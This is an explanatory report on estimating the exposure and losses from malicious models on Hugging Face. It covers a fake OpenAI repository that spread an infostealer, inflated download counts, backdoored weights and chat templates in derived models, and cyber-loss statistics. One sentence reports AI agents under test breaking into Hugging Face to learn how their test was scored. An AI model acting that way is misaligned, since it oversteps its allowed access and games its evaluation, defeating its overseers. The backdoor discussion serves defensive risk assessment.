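A model may consist of dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts only requests for selected files to avoid counting one download many times, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A discussion on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, adds that one of the default files is config.json, a small settings file. A GET request, which fetches the file, counts as a download, and so does a HEAD request, which asks only for details about it. A program that checks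 every morning whether a model has changed could therefore add 30 downloads a month without fetching any weights. The same discussion reports that all-time counts fell from one day to the next, for reasons outsiders can't determine.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently, treating everything that one IP address downloads within five minutes as a single download (*Datasets Download Stats*). This count still does not give the number of people, because a whole office may share an address and one person may use several.

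Counting unique downloaders requires logs of individual requests. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can get these logs, but only for models they have published themselves. The attacker is the one who publishes a malicious model, so in practice only Hugging Face could use the logs to count potential victims.

### The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

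On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference in the description was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the loader first ran decoy code that looked like model training, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. After several more steps, the victim's machine ran a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. The attack worked only on Windows, and on other systems the loader failed without an error message. Because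 the command was hosted on another site, the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 used an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. The downloads averaged nearly four a second, a rate that a simple script can produce.

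HiddenLayer gives no count of confirmed victims. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the attackers had distributed the malware to more than 240,000 computers. That figure would be right only if nearly every download came from a different real computer.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April. They contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. An estimate for the whole campaign would have to include their downloads.

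### From 244,000 downloads to a range of victims

The share of real downloads is the hardest to estimate. The ten accounts with less suspicious names made up 1.5% of the likes, and the same share of the downloads would be about 3,700. But likes require accounts and downloads do not, so the attacker could have inflated the downloads far more. As a rough comparison, the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 had 108 downloads in three days, and the five GGUF models of November had 2,428 in about a week. A repository at the top of the trending list probably drew more interest. A range from 0.1% to 10%, or 244 to 24,400 real downloads, covers most of the plausible cases.

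The remaining ranges in the table are also judgements, chosen to show the method. Some people download a model and never try it, which limits the share who ran the loader. A user could stop the attack by refusing the Windows prompt for administrator rights. Antivirus software could also block it, although the malware tried to exempt itself from Microsoft Defender.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Victims if this factor were known to equal its middle value |
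|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by real users | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 45 to 690 |
| Ran the loader | 10% | 30% | 90% | 15 to 2,000 |
| Used Windows | 40% | 60% | 90% | 12 to 2,500 |
| Not stopped by other defences | 20% | 40% | 80% | 13 to 2,300 |

The middle values give 244,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 176 victims. Using all the low values gives two victims, and using all the high values gives about 15,800. If each low-to-high range is a 90% range and the errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation for the example chain, there is a 90% chance that the number of victims is between about 12 and 2,500.

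The last column of the table shows how far that range would narrow if an investigator determined the value of a single factor. Learning the share of Windows users would hardly narrow it, whereas learning the share of real downloads would cut the ratio between the top and bottom of the range from about 210 to 15. That factor accounts for about three-quarters of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Further research into antivirus software or users' habits would therefore do little to narrow this estimate until somebody examined the download logs.

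The share not stopped by other defences should be estimated for the people who ran the loader, because they may be more likely than the average Windows user to accept the permission prompt as well.

Counting the machines that sent stolen data to the attacker would avoid the need to estimate compromised systems from downloads. HiddenLayer published the address of the server that received the data, so companies can search their own network records for it. Investigators who obtained the server could count the victims almost directly.

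### Popularity as exposure and as bait

Popularity is a reasonable measure of exposure for a legitimate model. If twice as many people use a model, an attacker who takes over its repository puts twice as many at risk.

The measure is much less reliable when the publisher is hostile, because popularity also attracts victims. In May, the inflated numbers probably helped put the fake repository at the top of the trending list, where real users would find it. Fake downloads can therefore lead to real ones, so subtracting the fakes does not show how many people would have come without them.

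An analyst who uses ordinary models to estimate the share of downloads that are real will overestimate it for malicious models, whose publishers have more reason to inflate the count. A security team that treats popularity as a sign of safety makes a worse mistake, because it relaxes its checks on the models whose counts attackers have inflated. The team could give more weight to signs that are harder to fake, such as a link to the repository from the developer's own website.

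### Flagged models in other people's code

A download count does not show whether anyone used the model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for more direct evidence of use. They took the 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed as flagged in January 2026 and searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They then used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones and Spaces whose code mentioned a flagged model.

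| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

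The starting list consists of flagged models, many of which are probably harmless, so these results are not a count of infections. The model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The one with the most fine-tuned copies, YOLO11, comes from Ultralytics, the company that develops the YOLO image-recognition software. If JFrog's estimate that 96% of "unsafe" flags are false applied to the whole list, about 680 of the models would be real threats. The study does not show how many of those are among the 3,757 that appear in code.

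A reference to a model is also weaker evidence than a record of someone loading it, because the name can appear in a test or in code that nobody runs any more. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests, 817 of the 5,040 repositories remained. They state that a reference does not guarantee that anyone loaded the model, and that their figures do not imply confirmed attacks.

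The 22.1% figure is not enough to show that developers ignore warnings, although it will often be quoted as proof. That claim would also require the same figure for similar models without a flag, and evidence of whether developers added the references before or after the flag. Actual use may be wider than the references suggest, because the search could not find private code or names that a program assembles while it runs.

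One download can lead to several victims if the downloader passes the model on, but the chain allows for at most one. Most of the 185 packages are container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Some of these images contain a sentiment classifier that scanners had flagged for its pickle file. The hub counts one download, by the developer, although everyone who installs the image also receives a copy of the model.

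### How often users let code run

No published study seems to measure how often people load hub models with settings that let code run. The available figures measure related things, and an analyst could easily use one of them in the chain by mistake.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how many models come with Python code that can run during loading. On Hugging Face, they found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million repositories, or 1.7%. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.6% on ModelScope, two other hubs, and all 42 repositories listed on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub had it. These are shares of repositories, and the share of loads could be much higher if these models are popular. The paper gives DeepSeek-R1, a widely used language model, as an example of one that users load by running such code.

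To load such a model with Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library, the user sets the option trust_remote_code to "True". Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions among developers about this option and its PyTorch equivalent. Many developers wrongly believed that the option only let the library read a model's descriptive data. Others understood the danger and avoided it, for example by downloading the model's files and editing them by hand. People who post about a problem are a poor sample for estimating how large each group is.

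Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models how comfortable they would be running certain loading scripts. Forty-four worried that the model might run arbitrary code when Keras's safe mode was off, but only eight did when it was on. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub with scanners. The sample is small and was recruited partly through social media, so the exact shares are unreliable, but such a large drop in concern suggests that a setting's name strongly affects how careful people are.

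Their confidence was partly misplaced. Until version 3.11.3, Keras silently ignored safe mode when a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format. Many users also run old versions. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads for three weeks in March 2025, after Keras 3.9.0 had fixed one of the flaws they had found. Version 3.9.0 had the most downloads, but two versions from 2023 together had about two million, though automated systems made some of these downloads. A company that asks its engineers whether they use safe mode should therefore also ask which version of Keras they have.

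Nguyen and colleagues examined 554 places in public code that loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flag, and judged 553 of them unsafe. The researchers had selected places where the flagged weakness could matter, so this result does not show how often developers in general load models unsafely. They also counted a missing setting as unsafe, but Keras turns safe mode on by default, so some of the 16 Keras cases may have been protected. The 48 places where developers had explicitly set trust_remote_code to "True" are clearer evidence of risky loading. The researchers found no step in any of the recurring code patterns that checked where a model came from or whether its file had changed.

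None of these figures can replace the 30% that the example chain used for P(loaded in a way that triggers it). A company can get a better estimate by searching its code for the commands that load models and recording the settings, library version and type of machine for each. This search will miss models that engineers try out by hand, so the company should also interview a few engineers.

### What a derived model inherits

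People often download a fine-tuned or converted copy instead of the original. Whether an attack reaches them depends on where it sits in the original model and which parts the copy keeps.

| Attack in the original | Fine-tuned copy | Converted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Code hidden in a pickle file | Usually lost, because saving the model writes a new file | Lost |
| Malicious script in the repository | Kept if the copy includes the script or points to it | Kept in the same way for safetensors; GGUF software does not need the script |
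| Backdoored weights | Often kept, sometimes weakened | Kept in safetensors; probably kept at the lower precision common in GGUF |
| Hidden instructions in the chat template | Kept unless someone replaces the template | Kept unless someone replaces the template |

The case in the first row is riskier than it looks because the person who makes the copy has to load the original, and the hidden code can run at that moment. An attacker could then steal that person's login details and publish malicious models under a trusted name. A hijacked account is one of the three threat scenarios that Siddiq and colleagues describe.

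A derived model can also inherit a risky format without inheriting an attack. Developers had fine-tuned the flagged sentiment classifier into 24 further models, of which only four had moved to safetensors and 20 still use a pickle-based format. Across the study, 43 of the 419 derived models (about 10%) were flagged themselves, compared with 0.8% of all models on Hugging Face in the same database. The shared format could explain much of the difference.

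The study's figures suggest that few flagged models inherited the flagged content from their parent, the model they were made from. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a named parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Unless scanners missed many parents, most of the flagged content was introduced when somebody made or uploaded the derived model. A company therefore can't rely on the parent's reputation to judge whether a derived model is safe.

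For backdoored weights and chat templates, an analyst should reduce the downloads of derived models by the share of copies that lose the attack, then add the result to the original model's downloads. The 419 derived models had 22,963 downloads in total. For code in a pickle file, adding the downloads of derived models would usually overstate the exposure.

### One base model, many victims

Many derived models come from a few originals. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, four flagged models account for 206 of the 419 copies, and YOLO11 alone accounts for 100. A backdoor in one of these originals could affect users of many different copies at once.

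Suppose 1,000 companies each use one derived model, and each model has a 1% chance of containing an inherited backdoor. If all the models come from different originals, about ten companies will have a backdoored model, and the number will almost always lie between 3 and 20. If they all come from the same original, and every copy keeps any backdoor the original had, there is a 99% chance that no company is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the worst-case total loss is far larger in the second.

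The same thing can happen inside one company. If it uses 20 models, each with a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is 18% if the models are unrelated and only 1% if they are all copies of a single original. But if one copy is backdoored, all 20 are. An analyst who treats related models as independent will overestimate how often the company has a problem and underestimate how many systems are affected when it does.

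The software that loads models connects them in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects built on Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and other frameworks often depend on the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch their models. They also describe an attack on Ultralytics' own package, in which attackers changed the files that download and load YOLO models so that they ran cryptocurrency-mining malware. The attack exposed even users who had chosen a harmless model, and model download counts would not have shown that they were at risk. A company's inventory should therefore record each model's name, the original model it was made from and the library that loads it.

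## How large the losses are

The example chain assumed a made-up average loss of $500,000 per incident. Nobody seems to have published a real loss figure for any malicious model, so analysts have to use general records of cyber incidents. Those records can give a reasonable estimate of a typical loss, but they are a poor guide to the rare large losses that make up most of the total.

### What one incident can cost

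Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 70,000 American insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. It sorts losses into payments to the attacker, business interruption, response and recovery, and liability to third parties. The table uses the same categories for two incidents and adds one for lost customers, which insurance claims rarely include.

| Form of loss | Stolen credentials | Corrupted answers for months |
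|---|---|---|
| Theft and extortion | Money taken from accounts, or a ransom for stolen data | Payments that the model wrongly approved |
| Interrupted business | Systems offline while staff check machines | Staff doing the model's work by hand |
| Response and recovery | Investigators, new passwords and keys, rebuilt machines | Investigators, a replacement model, a review of past answers |
| Fines and claims by others | Penalties and lawsuits over exposed personal data | Claims by customers who relied on wrong answers |
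| Lost customers | People who leave when they hear of the theft | People who leave over bad service, perhaps before anyone knows the cause |

Response costs appear in almost 70% of the claims in Verizon's data but make up only 29% of the money. Business interruption appears in about 10% of claims and makes up 22% of the money. Liability to third parties is rarer, at 6.4% of claims. The median liability loss is only about $22,000, but the top 2.5% exceed $4.1 million. Recent claims understate liability losses because lawsuits take years.

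The two incidents differ most in how the loss grows. A thief can use stolen credentials until the company revokes them, while each corrupted answer adds to the loss until somebody notices.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's model checks invoices and a backdoor makes it approve two false ones a week, worth $4,000 each. If the company finds out after 26 weeks, it has paid the attacker $208,000. It must then recheck the 100,000 invoices the model handled in that time, which at $3 each costs $300,000, more than the theft. If it had found out after four weeks, the total would have been about $78,000 instead of $508,000. For backdoors, an analyst therefore needs a distribution for the time to discovery as well as a cost per week.

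IBM's annual survey of data breaches in general found that they took an average of 183 days to identify and another 64 to contain, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Delay may not explain the whole difference, since a complicated breach takes longer to resolve and would cost more anyway.

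### Why there is no figure for malicious models

The closest published figures cover attacks on AI systems in general. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 21% of the breaches surveyed involved AI systems, their training data or their infrastructure. Model inversion, in which an attacker extracts sensitive data from a model, was the most expensive kind, at an average of $6.07 million. The victim is usually the model's owner, so this figure is a poor estimate of the loss to someone who downloads a malicious model. The public summary of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* doesn't give a separate figure for that loss.

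Insurers don't have a figure for losses from malicious models. The broker Willis does not yet see AI as a separate cause of cyber claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). This is only weak evidence that losses from malicious models have been small so far, because a claim may not mention the model. If a fake model installs a program that steals passwords, the insurer will probably file the case under malware or stolen credentials.

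### Borrowing from general cyber losses

The best-known public source is the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. It draws on a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Verizon's claims come from a group of insurers that pool their data. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) uses another 10,402 claims. Some researchers work directly from official disclosures. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), for example, compared incidents in regulatory filings with the share prices of about 3,000 American companies.

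| Source | Records | Typical loss | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | Public records, 2015–2024 | Median $603,000 | 5% above $32 million |
| Cyentia Institute | Incidents in the news, 2024 | Median $28.5 million | 5% above $787 million |
| Verizon | All paid insurance claims, 2019–2025 | Median $83,000 | 2.5% above $5 million |
| Verizon | 600 software supply chain claims | Median $253,000 | 2.5% above $100 million |
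| IBM | Interviews about 602 breaches, 2025–2026 | Average $4.99 million | – |

The medians differ by a factor of more than 300, mostly because of how incidents get into each dataset. Journalists tend to cover the most damaging incidents. Most incidents in Cyentia's database have no loss figure, and those that do tend to be large enough to lead to a lawsuit or appear in a company filing, which raises the median. Even these figures are usually too low, because they leave out indirect costs such as lost customers.

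Insurance claims include many small incidents, but only at organisations that bought insurance. Verizon left out claims on which the insurer paid nothing, about 45% of the total, so the median for all claims must be below $83,000. Policy limits also hide the true size of the largest losses. Losses from undiscovered backdoors are missing from every row.

In Cyentia's study, the median loss from incidents that occurred in 2024 was $950,000, and the ten-year median was $603,000. The study's headline figure, a rise to almost $3 million for a typical incident, is the 2024 end of a fitted trend rather than the median of that year's losses. Companies with revenue above $10 billion had a median loss of $2.2 million, and one in 20 of their losses exceeded $266 million. For companies with revenue below $100 million, the median was $357,000, and one in 20 losses exceeded $9.1 million.

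The software supply chain claims are the closest match to malicious models, and their median is three times that of all claims. But the category also includes faulty updates that were not malicious, and it contains only 15 of the 600 claims (2.5%). The effect is much smaller in IBM's survey, where a compromised supplier or business partner added $227,250, or less than 5%, to the cost of the average breach, according to the security vendor Cycode (2026).

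The choice of dataset can decide whether a safeguard looks worth buying. The example chain had 0.009 incidents a year, which gave an expected loss of $4,500 a year at $500,000 per incident. Using Cyentia's mean loss of $14 million instead would raise the expected loss to $126,000 a year, more than the $90,000 cost of the safeguard in the earlier examples. Much of that increase would be an error, because the chain's frequency covers every harmful incident, including those that end with staff wiping a laptop, while public records mostly contain incidents that somebody had to disclose. The loss and frequency estimates need to cover the same kind of incident.

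Using Cyentia's median instead would give about $5,400 a year, but an expected loss requires the mean. In this dataset the mean is 23 times the median, so it depends heavily on the few largest losses.

### Two curves through the same figures

Analysts usually describe the size of a loss with one of two distributions. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. In a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding a loss *x* falls as a power of *x*:

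P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α, for any x above m

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

The lognormal and Pareto curves can both pass through Cyentia's two published points, a median of $603,000 and a 95th percentile of $32 million. For the lognormal, the standard deviation of the logarithm must be ln(32,000,000 / 603,000) / 1.645, or about 2.41. For the Pareto, the probability of a larger loss falls tenfold between those points, from 50% to 5%, while the loss rises 53-fold. This gives α = ln 10 / ln 53, or about 0.58, and *m* = $182,000.

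| | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $603,000 | $603,000 |
| 95th percentile | $32 million | $32 million |
| 99th percentile | $166 million | $514 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $1.05 billion | $27 billion |
| Mean | $11 million | Infinite |

The mean loss is infinite because the tail index α is only 0.58. At that value, losses ten times as large are only 3.8 times as rare, so losses between $10 million and $100 million contribute about 2.6 times as much to the mean as losses between $1 million and $10 million. Each further tenfold band contributes about 2.6 times as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. At α = 1 each band contributes the same amount, and the sum is still infinite. The mean is finite only when α is above 1, because the contributions then shrink from band to band, and it equals αm / (α − 1).

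No company can lose an infinite amount, so in practice an analyst puts a ceiling on the loss. The mean then depends heavily on that ceiling. In this example, the mean is $16 million with a ceiling of $1 billion, $42 million with a ceiling of $10 billion, and $112 million with a ceiling of $100 billion.

Cyentia's reported mean of $14 million lies between the lognormal's $11 million and the $16 million of a Pareto with a $1 billion ceiling, so it doesn't show which curve is right. This Pareto has a minimum loss of $182,000, but more than half of Verizon's paid claims are smaller than that. A common compromise is to use a lognormal for ordinary losses and a Pareto for losses above a high threshold.

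### How heavy the tail is

Nobody disputes that a few large incidents account for most of the losses. In the insurer AXA XL's analysis of more than 300 of its own cyber claims, those above $1 million made up 88% of the losses, according to FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses* (2026). The disagreement is over whether the tail is so heavy that the loss distribution has no finite mean. Calling losses "heavy-tailed" doesn't settle this, because *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) applies the term to any distribution whose tail falls more slowly than an exponential, including the lognormal, which has a finite mean.

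In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per event. The index was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. With an index that low, the total number of identities lost grows faster than time. Doubling the observation period multiplies the total by about 2.7, because one of the extra events is likely to be larger than everything before it.

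Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest found in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016) that the number of records lost in American data breaches followed a lognormal distribution, and that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had grown over the previous decade. On their account, breach sizes vary so widely that record-breaking breaches should be expected even if the underlying process is stable.

Both studies measured breaches in records, but an analyst needs to estimate losses in money. Cyentia's researchers found that the cost of a breach does not rise in proportion to the number of records. If the cost grows as the number of records to the power *k*, the tail index for cost is the tail index for records divided by *k*. With *k* = 0.6, an index of 0.7 would become about 1.17, so the mean cost would be finite.

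Studies of financial losses still tend to find very heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7 from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020). *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and concluded that most cyber loss distributions have an infinite mean, regardless of business sector or type of risk.

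The newest evidence doesn't settle whether the tail is Pareto or lognormal. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024, and found more than 150 events that each harmed at least two organisations. They ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. A Pareto tail with an index of 0.74 was statistically plausible. Under that fit, an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly. They used the Pareto because they wanted a worst case.

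More data of the same kind may not soon settle which curve is right, because the curves differ most where there are fewest events, so I would calculate the loss with both. The choice matters less for a single company than the table suggests, because the company's value limits how much it can lose. An insurer has to add up the losses of thousands of companies, so its limit is far higher.

### When one model harms many organisations

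Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many claims arising from a single cause. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $500,000. It expects 100 claims a year, or $50 million. If the incidents are unrelated, the total will exceed about $62 million only one year in 100.

Now suppose that a tenth of each customer's risk comes from a base model that many of them use, directly or through derived models. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone compromises the base model, which would harm 1,000 customers at once. The insurer still expects 100 claims a year. In most years it will pay about $45 million, but one year in 100 it will pay about $545 million. Signing up another 10,000 similar customers makes the unrelated claims more predictable but doubles the cost of the shared event, so the insurer can't diversify this risk away.

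A compromised model hub could affect more organisations than any single compromised model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model hub Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored. There is no confirmed report that they altered any hosted models.

Analysts have to use ordinary software incidents to estimate the size of a shared loss. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021), insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of the 50 largest incidents involving several organisations, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. Three well-known attacks show how differently such events can unfold.

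| Attack | How it reached its victims | Estimated loss | How a malicious model differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | An update to Ukrainian accounting software, then from machine to machine | $10 billion, according to the US government | It usually does not spread by itself |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | An update from a trusted supplier, installed by about 18,000 customers | $90 million in insured losses, in an early estimate by BitSight and Kovrr | Users often choose a model themselves and may keep the same version for years |
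| MOVEit, 2023 | A flaw in file-transfer software connected to the internet | About $1 billion, in the data used by Henderson and colleagues | The attacker has to wait for someone to load or trigger it |

Even these totals are rough. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) attributes nearly a fifth of $18 billion in reported losses to NotPetya. That is at most $3.6 billion, about a third of the government's estimate. The SolarWinds figure covers only insured losses, and much of the harm was espionage, which is hard to value in dollars.

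NotPetya is probably the worst guide to losses from a malicious model, because its cost came from destroying data on every machine it could reach. SolarWinds is closer to a backdoored base model. The attackers had access to thousands of organisations but used it against only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies, because wider use would have increased the chance of discovery. The number of users of a compromised model is therefore an upper limit on the number of victims and may far exceed the actual number.

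A backdoored model could be harder to fix than any of the three. A supplier can send every customer a patch for faulty software, but nobody can patch the copies of a model that other people have fine-tuned, renamed and uploaded again.

### What insurers do about it

Insurers limit how much they pay for shared failures. Verizon found that software supply chain incidents were the type most likely to exhaust a policy. Many policies cover a customer's lost income when a supplier fails, but often only up to a sublimit, a lower cap within the overall limit. A company that expects to rely on its policy if a hub or a model provider fails should check the sublimit.

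Insurers also pass an unusually large share of cyber risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. PCS and PERILS track catastrophes for the industry. PCS counts a cyber event as a catastrophe when insured losses reach $250 million worldwide, while PERILS uses a threshold of $500 million in the United States. Reinsurers have no agreed way of modelling such events. Some build scenarios, such as an attack on the power grid. Henderson and colleagues cite worst cases from earlier scenario studies that range from 0.2% to 2% of gross domestic product. Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2023) later studied six scenarios and estimated losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion.

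Henderson and colleagues extended their Pareto tail instead. They estimated that an event the size of MOVEit occurs about every four years, and one a hundred times as large every 206 years. They estimated that the larger event would cost $200 billion, and argued that the insurance market can bear this because natural disasters have cost more than $100 billion five times in the past 20 years. The argument is a useful check on claims that cyber risk is uninsurable, but the 206-year estimate should carry little weight. Its standard deviation across resampled data was 621 years, and the calculation assumes that losses rise in proportion to the number of victims far beyond any event in the dataset. The calculation also can't account for kinds of shared failure that did not occur between 2020 and 2024, such as a backdoor in a popular base model.

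Some losses are not covered at all. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks, though it can be hard to prove who uploaded a model. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. A company that loses credentials to a malicious model file would normally claim on its cyber policy, but one whose model has given customers corrupted answers for months may have a harder time. Its cyber insurer could argue that nobody broke into its systems, and its liability insurer could cite an AI exclusion.

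## Estimating an attack rate from few or no events

The simplest way to estimate how often malicious models harm organisations is to divide the number of past incidents by the years of exposure. A single organisation will usually have had no incidents, which gives an estimated rate of zero. That estimate is not credible, because the organisation may just have been lucky. However, a clean record does rule out very high rates, and an analyst can use it to calculate an upper bound.

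### The rule of three

If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate of λ per organisation-year (one organisation observed for one year), the probability of none in n organisation-years is e^(−λn). The usual upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three says that if no incidents occur in n years, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate is about 3/n. A company with five years without an incident can therefore conclude only that its rate is probably below 0.6 incidents a year. If 40 such companies combine their records, they have 200 organisation-years without an incident, and the bound falls to 0.015 incidents a year.

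The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. The example chain for malicious models gave 0.009 incidents a year, and at that rate 200 organisation-years would pass without an incident about 17% of the time. The clean record therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the chain. Ruling out a rate of 0.009 would take 333 clean organisation-years, and ruling out 0.001 would take 3,000.

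Combining records also assumes that the companies' incidents are independent. Suppose 200 companies use the same base model, and each year there is a 10% chance that someone compromises it and harms them all. After one clean year, the rule gives a bound of 1.5%, even though each company's true rate is 10% and a clean year was 90% likely. For attacks that hit every company at once, the analyst should count years instead of organisation-years, so one clean year rules out almost no attack rates.

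### Incidents that nobody noticed

A record can be clean because nobody noticed the incidents. If organisations notice a share d of them, the record limits only the rate of noticed incidents, which is d × λ. The bound on the true rate becomes:

λ ≤ 3 / (d × n)

With 200 clean organisation-years, the bound is 3% a year if organisations notice half of their incidents, and 7.5% if they notice a fifth.

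Late discovery has a similar effect. Breaches in IBM's survey took about six months on average to identify. Suppose every incident took exactly six months to identify, and 200 companies each supplied a one-year record. The records could include only incidents from the first half of the year, so they would contain 100 useful organisation-years instead of 200, and the bound would double to 3%.

Attacks through software packages, bundles of reusable code that programmers install from public registries, can take a long time to discover. Arghire (2026) reports in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that attackers had been publishing malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, since August 2023. According to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026), public advisories did not cover all eight of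 the campaign's packages. A company that checked its software against the advisories could therefore have wrongly concluded that it had none of the malicious packages.

In March 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models from many providers. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python, withdrew the malicious versions within three hours. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock did not analyse an archive of the stolen data and link it to 2,488 corporate domains until August. Some of those companies may have recorded no attacks that spring.

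A company can estimate d by planting harmless test files that imitate an attack and counting how many its staff or monitoring tools report. The result applies only to the kind of attack the files imitate. For example, a test with fake credential stealers would not measure the company's chances of noticing backdoored weights.

### Combining a clean record with a prior

The chain needs a best estimate and a distribution around it, and an upper bound provides neither. Bayesian updating provides both, but the analyst has to start with a prior, which is a distribution describing what they believed about the rate before seeing the record. The gamma distribution is a convenient choice because it makes the arithmetic easy. Its density is proportional to:

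λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a / b. If incidents follow a Poisson process, as the rule of three assumes, the probability of k incidents in n organisation-years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives:

λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + n)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b. The updated estimate is therefore:

posterior mean = (a + incidents) / (b + organisation-years)

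The prior has the same effect as adding *a* incidents in *b* organisation-years to the observed record. The table shows the results for three priors after 200 organisation-years.

| Prior (a, b) | Estimate after no incidents | 95% upper bound after no incidents | Estimate after one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25% | 0.96% | 0.75% |
| (1, 0) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| (2, 100) | 0.67% | 1.58% | 1% |

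Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, (0.5, 0), when they have little information. The prior (1, 0) treats all rates as equally plausible and reproduces the rule of three exactly. An analyst who chose (2, 100) expected a rate of 2% before seeing that no attacks had been recorded.

The three analysts' estimates differ by a factor of 2.7, even though they have the same data. With no incidents, the numerator is just a, which the analyst chose. Someone who chose (0.01, 0) would get 0.005% a year. At $500,000 per incident, that is an expected loss of $25 a year, compared with about $3,300 for (2, 100). A record with no incidents isn't enough to tell which estimate is right.

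The choice of prior would matter little if the record were large and contained incidents. With 20 incidents in 2,000 organisation-years, the three priors in the table give estimates between 1.02% and 1.05%. Until such a record exists, an analyst should report the result for several priors and justify the choice of a and b.

### Borrowing a rate from software packages

An informative prior can come from expert judgement or from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose rate the analyst borrows. The obvious reference class for malicious models is malicious packages on PyPI and npm. Attackers have used both registries for years, and many companies count the malicious packages they find there.

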